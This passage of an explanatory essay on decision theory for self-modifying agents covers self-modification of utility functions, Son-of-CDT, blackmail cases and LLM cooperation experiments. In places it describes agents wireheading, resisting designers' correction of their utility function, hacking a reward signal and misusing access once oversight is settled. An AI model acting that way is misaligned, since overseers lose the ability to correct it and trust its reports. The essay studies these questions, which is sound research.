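| Only the final agent's score counts | Gains and losses during the search, such as those of a program that has to work while it improves |
| Tests are repeatable, so that the expected result depends only on the agent and the task | Environments that change, remember earlier tests or react to how the machine chose the agent |
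| The machine already knows the utility function in full | The need to discover how good an agent is by testing it |
| The budget is finite and known | Searches with no last step, and doubt about how many steps remain |
| Proofs use none of the budget | Trade-offs between thinking and acting |
| Every modification costs one unit | Agents that gain extra modifications by making them cheaper |

Wang and colleagues do not connect these assumptions with Newcomb's problem or with self-locating belief, but the assumptions remove most of what gives rise to either.

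The assumption that trials are repeatable rules out an environment that responds to the program making the choices. If a test result depends only on the tested agent and the task, it cannot depend on the machine's rule for accepting and rejecting agents, or on a scan of the agent's ancestors. In the notation of Newcomblike decision processes, neither the transition nor the reward has the policy as an argument. The assumption does allow a task in which a predictor reads the tested agent's code afresh each time, because the same agent always has the same expected result. A one-boxing agent will score higher on that task, so a machine that plans in the ordinary way will prefer it.

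The assumptions also ensure that the machine knows where it is in the tree. It observes the remaining budget, and its policy can use everything it has observed so far, which the proof treats as equivalent to knowing the full state. Since the budget falls by one at each step, the machine can tell any two decisions in a run apart. A node agent in the actual HGM system sees neither the budget nor the rest of the tree, so it could be in the position of Sleeping Beauty, who cannot tell two of her wakings apart. The theorem therefore supports the ordinary-planning view for a search procedure that sees everything, but it has much less bearing on the agents inside the tree.

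The theorem does not fully cover HGM's search procedure either. HGM keeps every agent and can return to any of them, whereas step 1 of the proof requires that rejected agents are permanently discarded. Suppose HGM has one modification left and must choose which of two agents on separate branches to modify. Agent A scores 0.70, and its next child would score 0.65. Agent B scores 0.40, and its next child would score 0.80 with probability 0.3 and 0.40 otherwise. A's CMP is 0.70 and B's is 0.52. But HGM keeps A even if it modifies B. If it modifies A, it ends with 0.70. If it modifies B, it ends with 0.80 with probability 0.3 and 0.70 otherwise, an average of 0.73, so modifying B is better despite its lower CMP. As Wang and colleagues point out, the quantity that corresponds to Q in the full tree is global metaproductivity. This mismatch does not undermine the ordinary-planning view, since global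 metaproductivity is also an expected value.

### Changing the rule that chooses

The theorem also assumes that the rule for accepting or rejecting agents stays the same throughout the run, even as the agents change. A program that can rewrite all of itself can also rewrite that rule, and might replace a good rule with a bad one.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at each step, both an act in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its later behaviour follows from that. The agent can make any such change at any time. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

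Whether this freedom is dangerous depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Here u_t is its present utility function, u_(t+1) and π_(t+1) are the utility function and policy it is about to adopt, and V is the value of everything after the present step:

- *Hedonistic*: E[ u_(t+1) + γV under the current policy ]
- *Ignorant*: E[ u_t + γV under the current policy ]
- *Realistic*: E[ u_t + γV under π_(t+1) ]

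In the paper's example, an agent earns rewards by playing chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility function to the constant 1. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.9, good play earns 0.6 per step, and an agent that no longer cares about chess earns 0.1 per step.

| Evaluation | Value of leaving the utility function alone | Value of setting it to 1 |
|---|---|---|
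| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

A hedonistic agent makes the change because it judges the future by the standards it will have then, and by those standards everything will be perfect. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a change is always optimal for it. An ignorant agent judges by its present standards but expects to keep acting as it does now, so it sees no difference between making the change and not making it, and might wreck itself by accident. Only a realistic agent both judges by its present standards and foresees what its altered self would do.

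If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent considers handing over to a policy that would act worse than the original after some observation. The agent gives every observation some chance of occurring, so the handover has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original policy, and an optimal agent will not make it. Any policy it does adopt is therefore as good as the original, and the same argument applies when that policy chooses its own successor. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, and it allows harmless changes, such as running the same policy on faster code.

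Hibbard proved an earlier result of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only when the change strictly increases expected value, and he showed that it never changes its utility function or its discounting. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of a strict increase and show that a realistic agent will make no harmful change, however it breaks ties. The difference matters because Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which are safe only if they break every tie in favour of doing nothing.

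"Safe" here means safe for the agent's original utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns may prefer to become one that has stopped learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the chessboard program to report wins, because the hack changes what the agent observes without changing its utility function.

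The theorem also assumes "modification independence": what the agent observes depends on its acts in the world and never directly on which policy or utility function it has installed. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption and think it reasonable if nothing outside can see the agent's internals. Newcomb's problem violates this assumption, because a predictor who scans the agent tomorrow will fill the opaque box or leave it empty according to the policy the agent installs tonight. One could still define a realistic value function with beliefs that account for the scan, and an agent that planned with it would install a one-boxing policy. But the agent would then have a reason to change its policy, so the proof that no change can improve on the original would fail.

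### Agents that choose almost perfectly

Real programs do not maximise expected utility exactly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that whether a nearly optimal agent will choose successors nearly as good as itself depends on the kind of error it makes.

They keep the 2016 model, including modification independence, and add four imperfections. An agent may choose acts that are slightly worse than the best ones, or it may choose perfectly but with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or a discount factor that makes it too impatient. They then ask how much value the agent could lose, measured from step t onwards, once it has had the chance to modify itself at every step before t. The worst cases for the first three are:

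- imperfect choice: ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ)
- wrong utility function: 2ε/(1 − γ)
- wrong beliefs: 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

In the first line, ε is the largest total loss the agent's choices can cause, as judged at the start. In the second, it is the largest error in the utility of a single step, and in the third, the largest error in the probability of any set of next observations.

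Only the worst-case loss from imperfect choice grows with time. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most an agent can earn from any point onwards is 10. The loss from imperfect choice starts at 0.01 and grows to about 0.1 by step 23, about 1 by step 45, and the whole 10 by step 67. The losses from a wrong utility function, wrong beliefs and impatience have fixed limits however long the agent runs. The limit is 0.2 for a wrong utility function and about 1.65 for wrong beliefs.

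The loss grows because future rewards are discounted. An agent could act perfectly for 66 steps and then hand control to a successor that never earns anything again. The loss is total when measured from step 67, but measured from the start it is only 10 × 0.9^66, which is less than 0.01, so the agent still counts as almost optimal. An agent that cannot modify itself and is within ε of the best at every step cannot reach such a state. Heavier discounting speeds up the decline, and with γ at 0.99 the loss would take about 900 steps to reach its maximum.

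An agent with a slightly wrong utility function still optimises that function perfectly, so it would regard a successor with a worse one as a bad choice. Its error therefore does not accumulate across successors.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decline this far. They also note that the loss is harmless if the discounting reflects what the designers care about. It becomes serious when the designers care about the distant future and added the discount only to make the calculation manageable. HGM's search procedure has some protection that the agents in this model lack, because it never hands over control. It runs the same tests on every version and can return to an ancestor if a branch turns out badly.

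### Leaving the choice to a causal decision theorist

Some defenders of the ordinary-planning view argue that designers should therefore build an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and let it choose its own successor.

The argument starts with designers who have some hardware and a utility function, and who want to run whichever program will produce the most utility. If a program can affect the world only through its acts, a CDT agent is the best one to run. If it can also affect the world in other ways, for example because other parties read its code, the best program depends on who those parties are and what they react to. The designers probably don't know this. A capable CDT agent could find out, then shut itself down and run a different program on the same machine. The program it would run is called Son-of-CDT. This might be a one-boxer, or it might be a program with no simple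 description, shaped by facts such as a powerful neighbour's hostility to a particular kind of software. In either case, the CDT agent would have chosen it because installing it has the best consequences, which is what the designers wanted.

One objection is that nobody understands Son-of-CDT, so designers who know exactly how a CDT agent reasons may still have little idea what it will turn into. The reply is that designers who trust the agent's decisions should also trust its choice of successor, since that is a decision like any other. If they don't trust its decisions, they have a problem that a better decision theory won't fix.

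The reply is correct for a perfect optimiser in an environment that does not respond to its internals, and the theorem about realistic agents more or less proves it. It is less convincing for the agents that people are likely to build. Designers usually come to trust an agent because it has acted well so far, but the agent that hands over to a useless successor at step 67 has a perfect record until then. Unlike most other decisions, choosing a successor with a small tolerance for error now can permit a very large error later.

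The appeal to trust also does not account for predictions made before the agent chooses a successor. A CDT agent compares successors by the effects of installing them, so a prediction already made has no influence on its choice. If the predictor has already scanned the agent and either filled the box or left it empty, a successor that takes one box looks $1,000 worse than one that takes both, so the agent will install the one that takes both. Defenders accept this loss and expect it to be small, because the agent can replace itself soon after it starts running and will then be ready for every later predictor. Critics reply that the loss may continue after the handover, since others could aim blackmail at any program that a CDT agent would build.

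## The view that Newcomb's problem arises: what a causal agent turns itself into

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a capable agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would remove only some of the theory's faults by modifying itself. They accept that it would give up much of the behaviour CDT's critics complain about. But the agent judges each possible replacement by its causal effects alone, so the same reasoning that makes it take both boxes also affects which successor it builds.

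### An agent that is about to be copied

Their main example uses a copy of the agent in place of a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cares only about its own payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the players are two copies of one deterministic program, and both know it. They will act alike, so each will get either 2 or 1. A CDT agent still treats the other player's act as fixed, because its own act doesn't cause the other's. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so both copies defect and get 1 each. Many decision theorists, including David Lewis and James Joyce, think defecting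 is the rational choice even against a perfect copy.

Soares and Fallenstein then let the agent modify itself at two points:

1. At t = 1, the agent may modify itself.
2. At t = 2, someone copies it.
3. At t = 3, each copy may modify itself.
4. At t = 4, the copies play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the agent does not modify itself at t = 1, its copies will defect and get 1 each. If it turns itself into a program that cooperates with its copy, both copies will inherit the change and get 2 each. The change causes the better result, so CDT recommends it.

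Now suppose the agent misses this chance, and each copy considers the same change at t = 3. A copy that becomes a cooperator expects 2p, and a copy that stays as it is expects 2p + 1. Neither changes, and both get 1. Each copy overlooks that the other is making the same comparison and will reach the same answer, so deciding to change would have given them 2 each. A copy would sacrifice up to 1 unit to avoid the change, though before the copying the agent would have sacrificed up to 1 unit to make it.

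The agent wants the same things at t = 3 as at t = 1, but by t = 3 it also holds the other copy's behaviour fixed when comparing its options. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimisation target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's optimisation target changes over time, and at any moment the agent would like to stop it from changing.

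Copying an agent makes the tree branch. A CDT agent at the root wants its leaves, the versions at the ends of the branches, to cooperate with one another. But if the root has not modified itself to bring this about before the tree branches, no leaf will make that change in order to cooperate with the others.

An agent that modifies itself partway down the tree gets only partial cooperation among its leaves. Suppose a CDT root splits into two copies, A and B, before modifying itself. A and B then each modify themselves and split into two leaves. A can affect its own leaves, so it makes them cooperate with each other. It cannot affect B's leaves, so it makes its own leaves defect against them, and B does the same. If every leaf plays every other leaf once, each gets 2 against its sibling and 1 against each of its two cousins, for a total of 4. If the root had modified itself before splitting,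 each leaf would have got 6.

This assumes that each copy cares about its own payoff. If both copies instead want the highest total, cooperating is worth 3 + p and defecting 2 + p, so a CDT agent cooperates without any modification. Node agents would have no dilemma among themselves if their only aim was for the search to end with a good program, but they would if each wanted its own branch to win. A shared goal would not protect them from predictors outside the tree.

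### Son-of-CDT

*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article on the reference website Arbital, describes what a CDT agent would write if it could write any successor it liked. At 7am, the agent in its example gains the ability to rewrite its own code. The rewrite can affect a prediction based on a scan at 8am, but not one based on a scan at 6am. The agent therefore wants its successor to take one box if the predictor's information dates from after 7am, and both boxes if it dates from before. It also wants its successor to cooperate with a clone made after 7am and to defect against one made earlier.

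On this account, Son-of-CDT respects only correlations formed after the CDT agent modifies itself. The CDT agent does not need to foresee which problems its successor will face, because this rule covers all of them.

The successor's cut-off never moves, and according to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents that the successor creates will treat the same moment as special. A CDT agent's own cut-off is always the present, so its optimisation target drifts, unlike its successor's.

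A causal diagram makes the cut-off easier to see. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents an agent's decision theory as a separate variable and compares theories by supposing that someone imposes one on a whole population, for instance through education. Installing a successor is a similar intervention on a single agent. The diagram can have an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction only if the predictor examines the agent after the installation.

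Two versions of Newcomb's problem each have a perfect predictor and the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. In the first, a CDT root installs its successor, and the predictor then reads the successor's code and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. In the second, the predictor read the root's code before the change, worked out which successor the root would install, and prepared the box accordingly. Let p be the root's probability that the box in the second version is already full.

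| | Root's estimate for a one-boxing successor | Root's estimate for a two-boxing successor | Successor installed | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads the successor after the change | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-boxer | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor read the root before the change | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | Two-boxer | $1,000 |

Both predictors know which program will face the boxes. As Arbital points out, the agent treats them differently only because it thinks it can affect one prediction but not the other. A functional decision theorist would see no difference and install a one-boxer in both cases.

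A successor may not know when the predictor got its information. Let r be the probability that the predictor reads the successor rather than the root. As the root sees it, a one-boxing successor gains $999,000 over a two-boxing one if the predictor reads the successor, and loses $1,000 if it read the root. One-boxing is therefore better whenever r is above 0.001, so with these prizes Son-of-CDT takes both boxes only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the predictor read the root.

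### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein point out that, because the cut-off is fixed, the agent's successors will handle problems that began in the agent's past as badly as CDT does. Anyone who has the agent's original source code can set up such a problem.

The first case is ordinary blackmail. A program has grown rich by trading on the stock market. An honest researcher who can predict a program perfectly from its source code obtains a copy of it. The researcher also has a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the program can stop it by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very averse to risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the program will pay.

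After the release, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. The researcher would never have threatened an agent that was certain to refuse. A CDT agent that learns someone is about to steal its current code can see this too, and will pay for a way to bind itself to refuse.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's *original* source code. The agent knows the situation and can modify itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and allows for it in the prediction. The agent would do best to make itself refuse, because the researcher could then deduce this from the original code and would leave the agent alone.

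A CDT agent declines the change. It reasons that the researcher's decision depends on a simulated agent run from the original code, and that the real agent does not cause the simulated agent's choices. If the simulated agent makes itself refuse, the researcher won't make the threat, and it doesn't matter what the real agent does. If the simulated agent does not, the researcher will make the threat anyway, and the real agent is better off free to pay.

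| | Simulated agent makes itself refuse | Simulated agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Real agent makes itself refuse | $0 | −$150 million |
| Real agent does not | $0 | −$100 million |

This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes, with larger sums. The real and simulated agents run the same code in the same situation, so only the top-left and bottom-right results can occur. The CDT agent's reasoning leads it to the bottom-right result, and it loses $100 million.

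The agent would even pay to avoid the protective change. If q is its probability that the simulated agent does not make itself refuse, the change raises its expected loss from $100 million × q to $150 million × q. Soares and Fallenstein note that q could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. The agent would then pay $49 million to prevent the change and another $100 million in ransom. It would consider this total loss of $149 million a saving of $1 million, because it expects to lose $150 million if the change happens.

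An earlier warning would not help, because the original code exists from the agent's first moment. Even if the agent could modify itself before the theft, it would decline for the same reason. Choosing whole policies instead of single acts would not help either if the agent still counted only their causal effects.

Uncertainty about which code the blackmailer has read helps the agent, though less than in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent must commit itself without knowing whether the blackmailer will use its original code or its current code, and assumes that a blackmailer with the original code will certainly blackmail it. If it stays willing to pay, it loses $100 million either way. If it makes itself refuse, it loses $150 million when the blackmailer uses the original code and nothing otherwise. Refusing is better if the chance that the blackmailer uses the current code is more than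 one in three.

### Would a CDT agent really build this successor?

People in online forums have argued for years about whether Son-of-CDT behaves as Arbital describes. Some think that a CDT agent would install a successor that one-boxes in every case, because such a successor would get the million from both predictors and an agent that wants money should prefer the program that makes more. The usual reply is that this comparison lets the contents of the box vary with the agent's choice of successor, even when the predictor prepared the box before that choice. In that case, a CDT agent treats the contents as fixed. If it reasoned that the predictor must have foreseen its choice, it would already one-box and would not need a successor to do it.

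A better objection is that the agent's options may not include a theory with a built-in date, because standard CDT doesn't specify how an agent modifies itself. The agent might have to choose among a few complete decision theories instead of dictating what its successor will do in every case. The exception for old predictions may also cost more than it is worth. The CDT agent calculates that the exception earns $1,000 each time the successor meets a predictor that read the root, or $500 per problem on average if half of all predictors are like that. An agent that would have to spend more than this on writing and maintaining the exception would install a plain one-boxer. A predictor that had read the root would foresee this and fill the box, so the agent would end up richer for leaving the exception out.

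Such luck matters less in Retro Blackmail. The agent thinks the exception saves it up to $50 million, so it will go to some trouble to include the exception. Arbital's description is therefore more reliable for large threats than for small prizes.

Arbital's description also assumes that other parties respond to what an agent does or would do, not to how it decides. Arbital calls such problems "fair". Newcomb's problem is fair, but a problem in which a powerful neighbour attacks a particular kind of software is not. A real successor might face both kinds, and its design would then reflect both.

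Researchers also disagree about whether outsiders could exploit Son-of-CDT as a class. Suppose a CDT agent proposes how to divide $10 with a rival, who can accept or leave both with nothing. If the rival is known to reject anything below $9.99, the CDT agent will offer $9.99, because it prefers a cent to nothing. Proponents of functional decision theory say that such a rival could apply the same policy to any successor the CDT agent builds, because the CDT agent will regard that policy as settled. Sceptics reply that a CDT agent influences nearly every program created after it, so the rival would have no clear way to tell which ones count as its successors, and that a successor could also hide its origins. Proponents answer that the rival can recognise Son-of-CDT by its algorithm, without knowing its ancestry. The sceptics' point is weaker still in a search tree, because the archive lists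 every version's parent.

### Old code and imperfect predictions

A practical objection is that nobody reads root programs in order to blackmail their descendants. Present systems also make it difficult to predict descendants from the root. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, random draws decide which agents produce children and a language model writes the changes, so one could not work out the fiftieth version from the root. Someone who wanted to predict that version would do better to obtain its current code, and a CDT root has a causal reason to prepare its successors for people who read their code.

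But a blackmailer only needs to predict whether the fiftieth version will pay, not every line of its code. That may be much easier to infer from the root if the descendants inherit its way of deciding. The prediction also doesn't have to be certain. A risk-neutral blackmailer who gains $100 million when the agent pays and loses $150 million when it refuses will make the threat if the chance of payment is above 60%. The researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's example is more cautious and would need a higher chance.

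Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that only perfect predictors create these problems. They imagine an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect the agent to. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperation is the better policy only if the programmers are right more than 75% of the time, far above the 50.05% required in the standard Newcomb's problem.

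The threshold also depends on what the other player does when its choice doesn't match. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied how language models reason when they learn that another player resembles them. Some models treated the degree of similarity as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most often, they assumed that it would otherwise defect, though a few assumed that it would do the opposite. If it otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2m, where m is the probability of a match, and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold falls from 75% to 50%.

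### What in a real search would create the problem

Public code is the clearest case. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses FairBots, programs that read another player's source code and cooperate if they can prove that it will cooperate with them. A CDT agent facing a FairBot sees an incentive to defect, because its act has no effect on the FairBot's. But no program can defect against a FairBot while the FairBot cooperates, so the CDT agent can't get the extra payoff that gives it this incentive. If the FairBot will read the successor's code, a CDT root installs a cooperator and gets 2. If the FairBot has already decided by reasoning from the root's code, the root installs a defector and gets 1. A team that publishes the root of its search and keeps later versions private makes the second situation more likely.

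Searches also produce many agents that run on one base model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives, every leaf of the search tree uses the same language model for most of its reasoning. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies are still rare in practice, because they need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding code and instructions. Leaves differ in their surrounding code by design, so they are very similar but not identical.

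Close resemblance may be enough to change what language models do. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. When the instructions did not mention similarity, all but GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The experimenters then told the models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as a CDT agent would, and tended to describe the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels.

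These results come from ten trials per setting, and some models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, so they may have been reacting to the word "similarity" more than to any real correlation. Still, the results suggest that a search built on one of the six models would not start from a CDT root, and that its leaves might cooperate in pairs without any earlier modification. Kundu and colleagues found much less cooperation with more than two players, and their mathematical model of similar agents also suggests that larger groups have more difficulty cooperating. In that model, a stable outcome can fall short of the best strategy that all n players could share by at most a fraction 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs, where b is the probability that another player would follow a change of strategy. With b at 95%, this limit is 5% for two agents and 37% for ten.

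The remaining case, and probably the most common, is developers who predict their own agents. They have the code of every version and can run any of them in tests. If they examine each new version before deciding what to let it do, a CDT root has a causal reason to build successors that will pass the examination and behave as predicted afterwards. But the developers might instead conclude from a study of the root that none of its descendants will misuse internet access, and grant access for the whole search. A successor that the root creates afterwards will treat this permission as already settled, like the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem. It may have other reasons not to misuse the access, but the developers' trust will not be one of them unless they are going to check again.

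## How evidential, policy-selecting and functional theories choose a successor

When the predictor has already read the root's code, a CDT root installs a two-boxer, which finds an empty box. A root that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) or functional decision theory (FDT) installs a one-boxer, which collects $1,000,000. When the predictor instead reads the successor after the change, all four roots install a one-boxer. The EDT, UDT and FDT roots make the same choice in both versions of the example, but for different reasons, which matter in other cases.

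For each possible successor, an EDT root estimates the probability that the box is full, given that it installs that successor. A perfect predictor that read the root foresaw the installation, so installing a one-boxer is conclusive evidence that the box is full. The root expects $1,000,000 from a one-boxer and $1,000 from a two-boxer. It doesn't matter when the predictor read the root, because EDT treats evidence about the past the same way as evidence about the future.

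An FDT root reaches the same two figures by different reasoning. The predictor had to work out what the root's decision procedure would output, so when the root supposes a different output, it also supposes a different prediction. A UDT root compares whole rules, and none does better than "install a one-boxer, regardless of when the predictor looked", which earns $1,000,000 in both versions.

EDT and FDT roots can choose different successors if the predictor ignores the root's reasoning. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the root's developers used compiler A, and the root cannot tell which compiler they used. Half of all roots were built with compiler A. In the past, 90% of those roots installed one-boxers, and 90% of the others installed two-boxers. An EDT root expects $900,000 from a one-boxer and $101,000 from a two-boxer, so it installs a one-boxer. An FDT root installs a two-boxer,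 because the compiler doesn't depend on what the root's decision procedure outputs, and a two-boxer gets $1,000 more whichever compiler was used.

UDT could make either choice, depending on how it is formulated. Dai's original description counts the consequences of an output wherever the program runs, which would lead to the same choice as FDT. But in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write UDT with ordinary conditional probabilities and regard it as closer to EDT in spirit. A UDT agent of that kind might treat its own policy as evidence about the compiler.

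### Evidential Blackmail

EDT looks better than CDT in the two-predictor example, but an EDT agent also has reason to replace itself. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case they call Evidential Blackmail. An agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will force out the head of a company it has invested in, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and uses the agent's source code to predict perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if and only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

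An EDT agent that receives the message pays. Given the message, paying implies no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal. It only ensures that the agent receives the message only when there is no scandal, and each message then costs it $100 million.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
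|---|---|---|---|
| Agent disposed to pay | Receives the message, loses $100 million | Receives nothing, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent disposed to refuse | Receives nothing, loses nothing | Receives the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An EDT agent can also do this calculation before any message arrives. At that point its disposition is no evidence about the scandal, so it would give up as much as $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse. If it can write a successor, it will write one that refuses. CDT agents refuse without modification because they know paying has no effect on the scandal.

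Self-knowledge does not stop the EDT agent from paying here, though some of the theory's defenders think it helps the agent in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a termite infestation in place of the scandal. An EDT agent with perfect knowledge of its own inclinations still pays, because paying is linked to good news through the researcher's decision to send the letter. An FDT agent refuses because it reasons that if it had paid, the researcher would have predicted this and not sent the letter, but the termites would still be there.

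EDT can also discourage an agent from making a good modification. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny probability of reversing its choice, and an agent struck by a ray needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent is nearly sure that it takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck it, so it takes the $1. CDT and FDT agents ignore this correlation and take the $100. An EDT root that is nearly sure it will keep its current code could similarly reject a better successor, because installing the successor would be evidence that something had corrupted the root's memory.

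### When a successor is one decision among several

Installing a successor is seldom an agent's last decision, and it may not be the first. In their work on sequences of decisions, Everitt and colleagues found one natural way to extend CDT but two ways to extend EDT. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen so far, a its next act, e the next observation and π its plan for all later steps. When the agent works out the value of a plan, it uses one of these probabilities for e:

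- causal: μ(e | h, do(a))
- action-evidential: μ(e | h, a)
- policy-evidential: μ(e | h, a, π)

It then adds the utility of e to the value of what follows, calculated in the same way. It allows only plans that the agent would carry out at each later step. CDT needs no separate policy version because a causal agent does not treat its own acts as evidence, so including its later acts in the calculation gives it no evidence about the next observation.

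Everitt and colleagues give an example that is close to buying a successor, because the agent can pay to change how it will later choose. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, it may pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. The CDT agent signs because it values signing and then one-boxing at $700,000, and not signing at $501,000. Both kinds of EDT agent refuse, since they expect to take one box anyway and value that at $990,000.

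Both kinds of EDT agent would prefer not to look into the opaque box before choosing, because they would take both boxes once they had looked. The action-evidential agent expects $501,000 if it looks, because it does not treat looking as evidence about the contents. The policy-evidential agent expects only $11,000, because it treats its plan to take both boxes afterwards as evidence that the opaque box is empty. The action-evidential agent would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and the policy-evidential agent up to $979,000. A root that could read the predictor's records before choosing its successor would be in a similar position.

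Conditioning on the whole plan sometimes leads to worse choices. In another example, an agent has an even chance of carrying a parasite that lowers its utility by 10 units and makes its hosts fond of cats. A doctor can remove the parasite, but going to the doctor reduces the agent's utility by 4 units. If the agent doesn't go, it may meet a kitten, which infected agents are more likely to stroke. Stroking the kitten adds 1 unit, but both kinds of EDT agent would leave it alone, since stroking it would be evidence that they have the parasite.

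| | Value of seeing the doctor | Value of not going | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential agent | −4 | −4.3 | Goes |
| Policy-evidential agent | −4 | −3.5 | Does not go |

Before it has met a kitten, the policy-evidential agent treats its plan to ignore one as a sign that it is healthy. Its actual chance of infection is still one half, so it loses about 5 units on average by staying away.

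The same structure could arise in a program that chooses successors. Suppose the root has a 50% chance of having a hidden fault that makes programs more likely to choose reckless successors, and that an audit would find and repair it. A policy-evidential root that plans to choose a careful successor may take the plan as evidence that it lacks the fault, and skip the audit. An action-evidential root doesn't get this evidence until it makes the choice, so with the numbers above it would run the audit.

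### Policy selection and counterfactual mugging

An agent that writes a successor is choosing a policy, whatever decision theory it follows, because the successor's code fixes what the successor will do in each situation. A UDT agent treats all its decisions as choices of policy. This matters in counterfactual mugging, where the agent is asked for $100 if a coin lands heads, and receives $10,000 on tails if the predictor expects that it would have paid on heads. Before the coin is tossed, a disposition to pay has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

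If the root's successor will face the problem, the best choice of successor depends on when the root chooses and what theory it uses.

| When the root installs its successor | CDT root | EDT root | UDT or FDT root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | One that pays | One that pays | One that pays |
| After the toss and the prediction, but before learning how the coin landed | One that refuses | One that pays | One that pays |
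| After learning that the coin landed heads | One that refuses | One that refuses | One that pays |

In the middle row, the prediction has already been made, so the CDT root can no longer affect it. It sees only the $50 expected cost of installing a payer and no longer installs one. The EDT root still does, because it regards installing a payer as evidence that the predictor expected payment. Once it learns that the coin landed heads, it can no longer get the $10,000, so it installs a successor that keeps the $100.

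Retro Blackmail, in which the blackmailer has the agent's original code, shows the same contrast. The CDT agent does not modify itself to refuse, because the modification would have no causal effect on the blackmailer's simulation. An EDT agent that has not yet received a threat does modify itself, because doing so is evidence that the simulated agent did too. The EDT agent gives in to Evidential Blackmail because it decides after the message has arrived.

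UDT agents avoid this by never updating the probabilities they use to compare policies. The FDT formula has a similar effect. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an FDT agent responds to an observation by changing which output it considers. When it sees heads, it works out what its decision procedure should output for the input "heads". That output also determines what the predictor expects when the coin lands tails, so the agent pays and, if it can install a successor, installs one that pays.

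An agent of this kind gives in to some threats. Suppose a blackmailer threatens everyone it expects to pay and sometimes threatens a refuser by mistake. If paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than 0.1% of refusers. In Retro Blackmail, where paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, it would refuse if the error rate were below two-thirds.

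### Why an ideal UDT agent keeps its decision rule

Demski and colleagues study reflective consistency. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it over time. They prove results for both UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, which chooses its response to each observation separately, and UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once.

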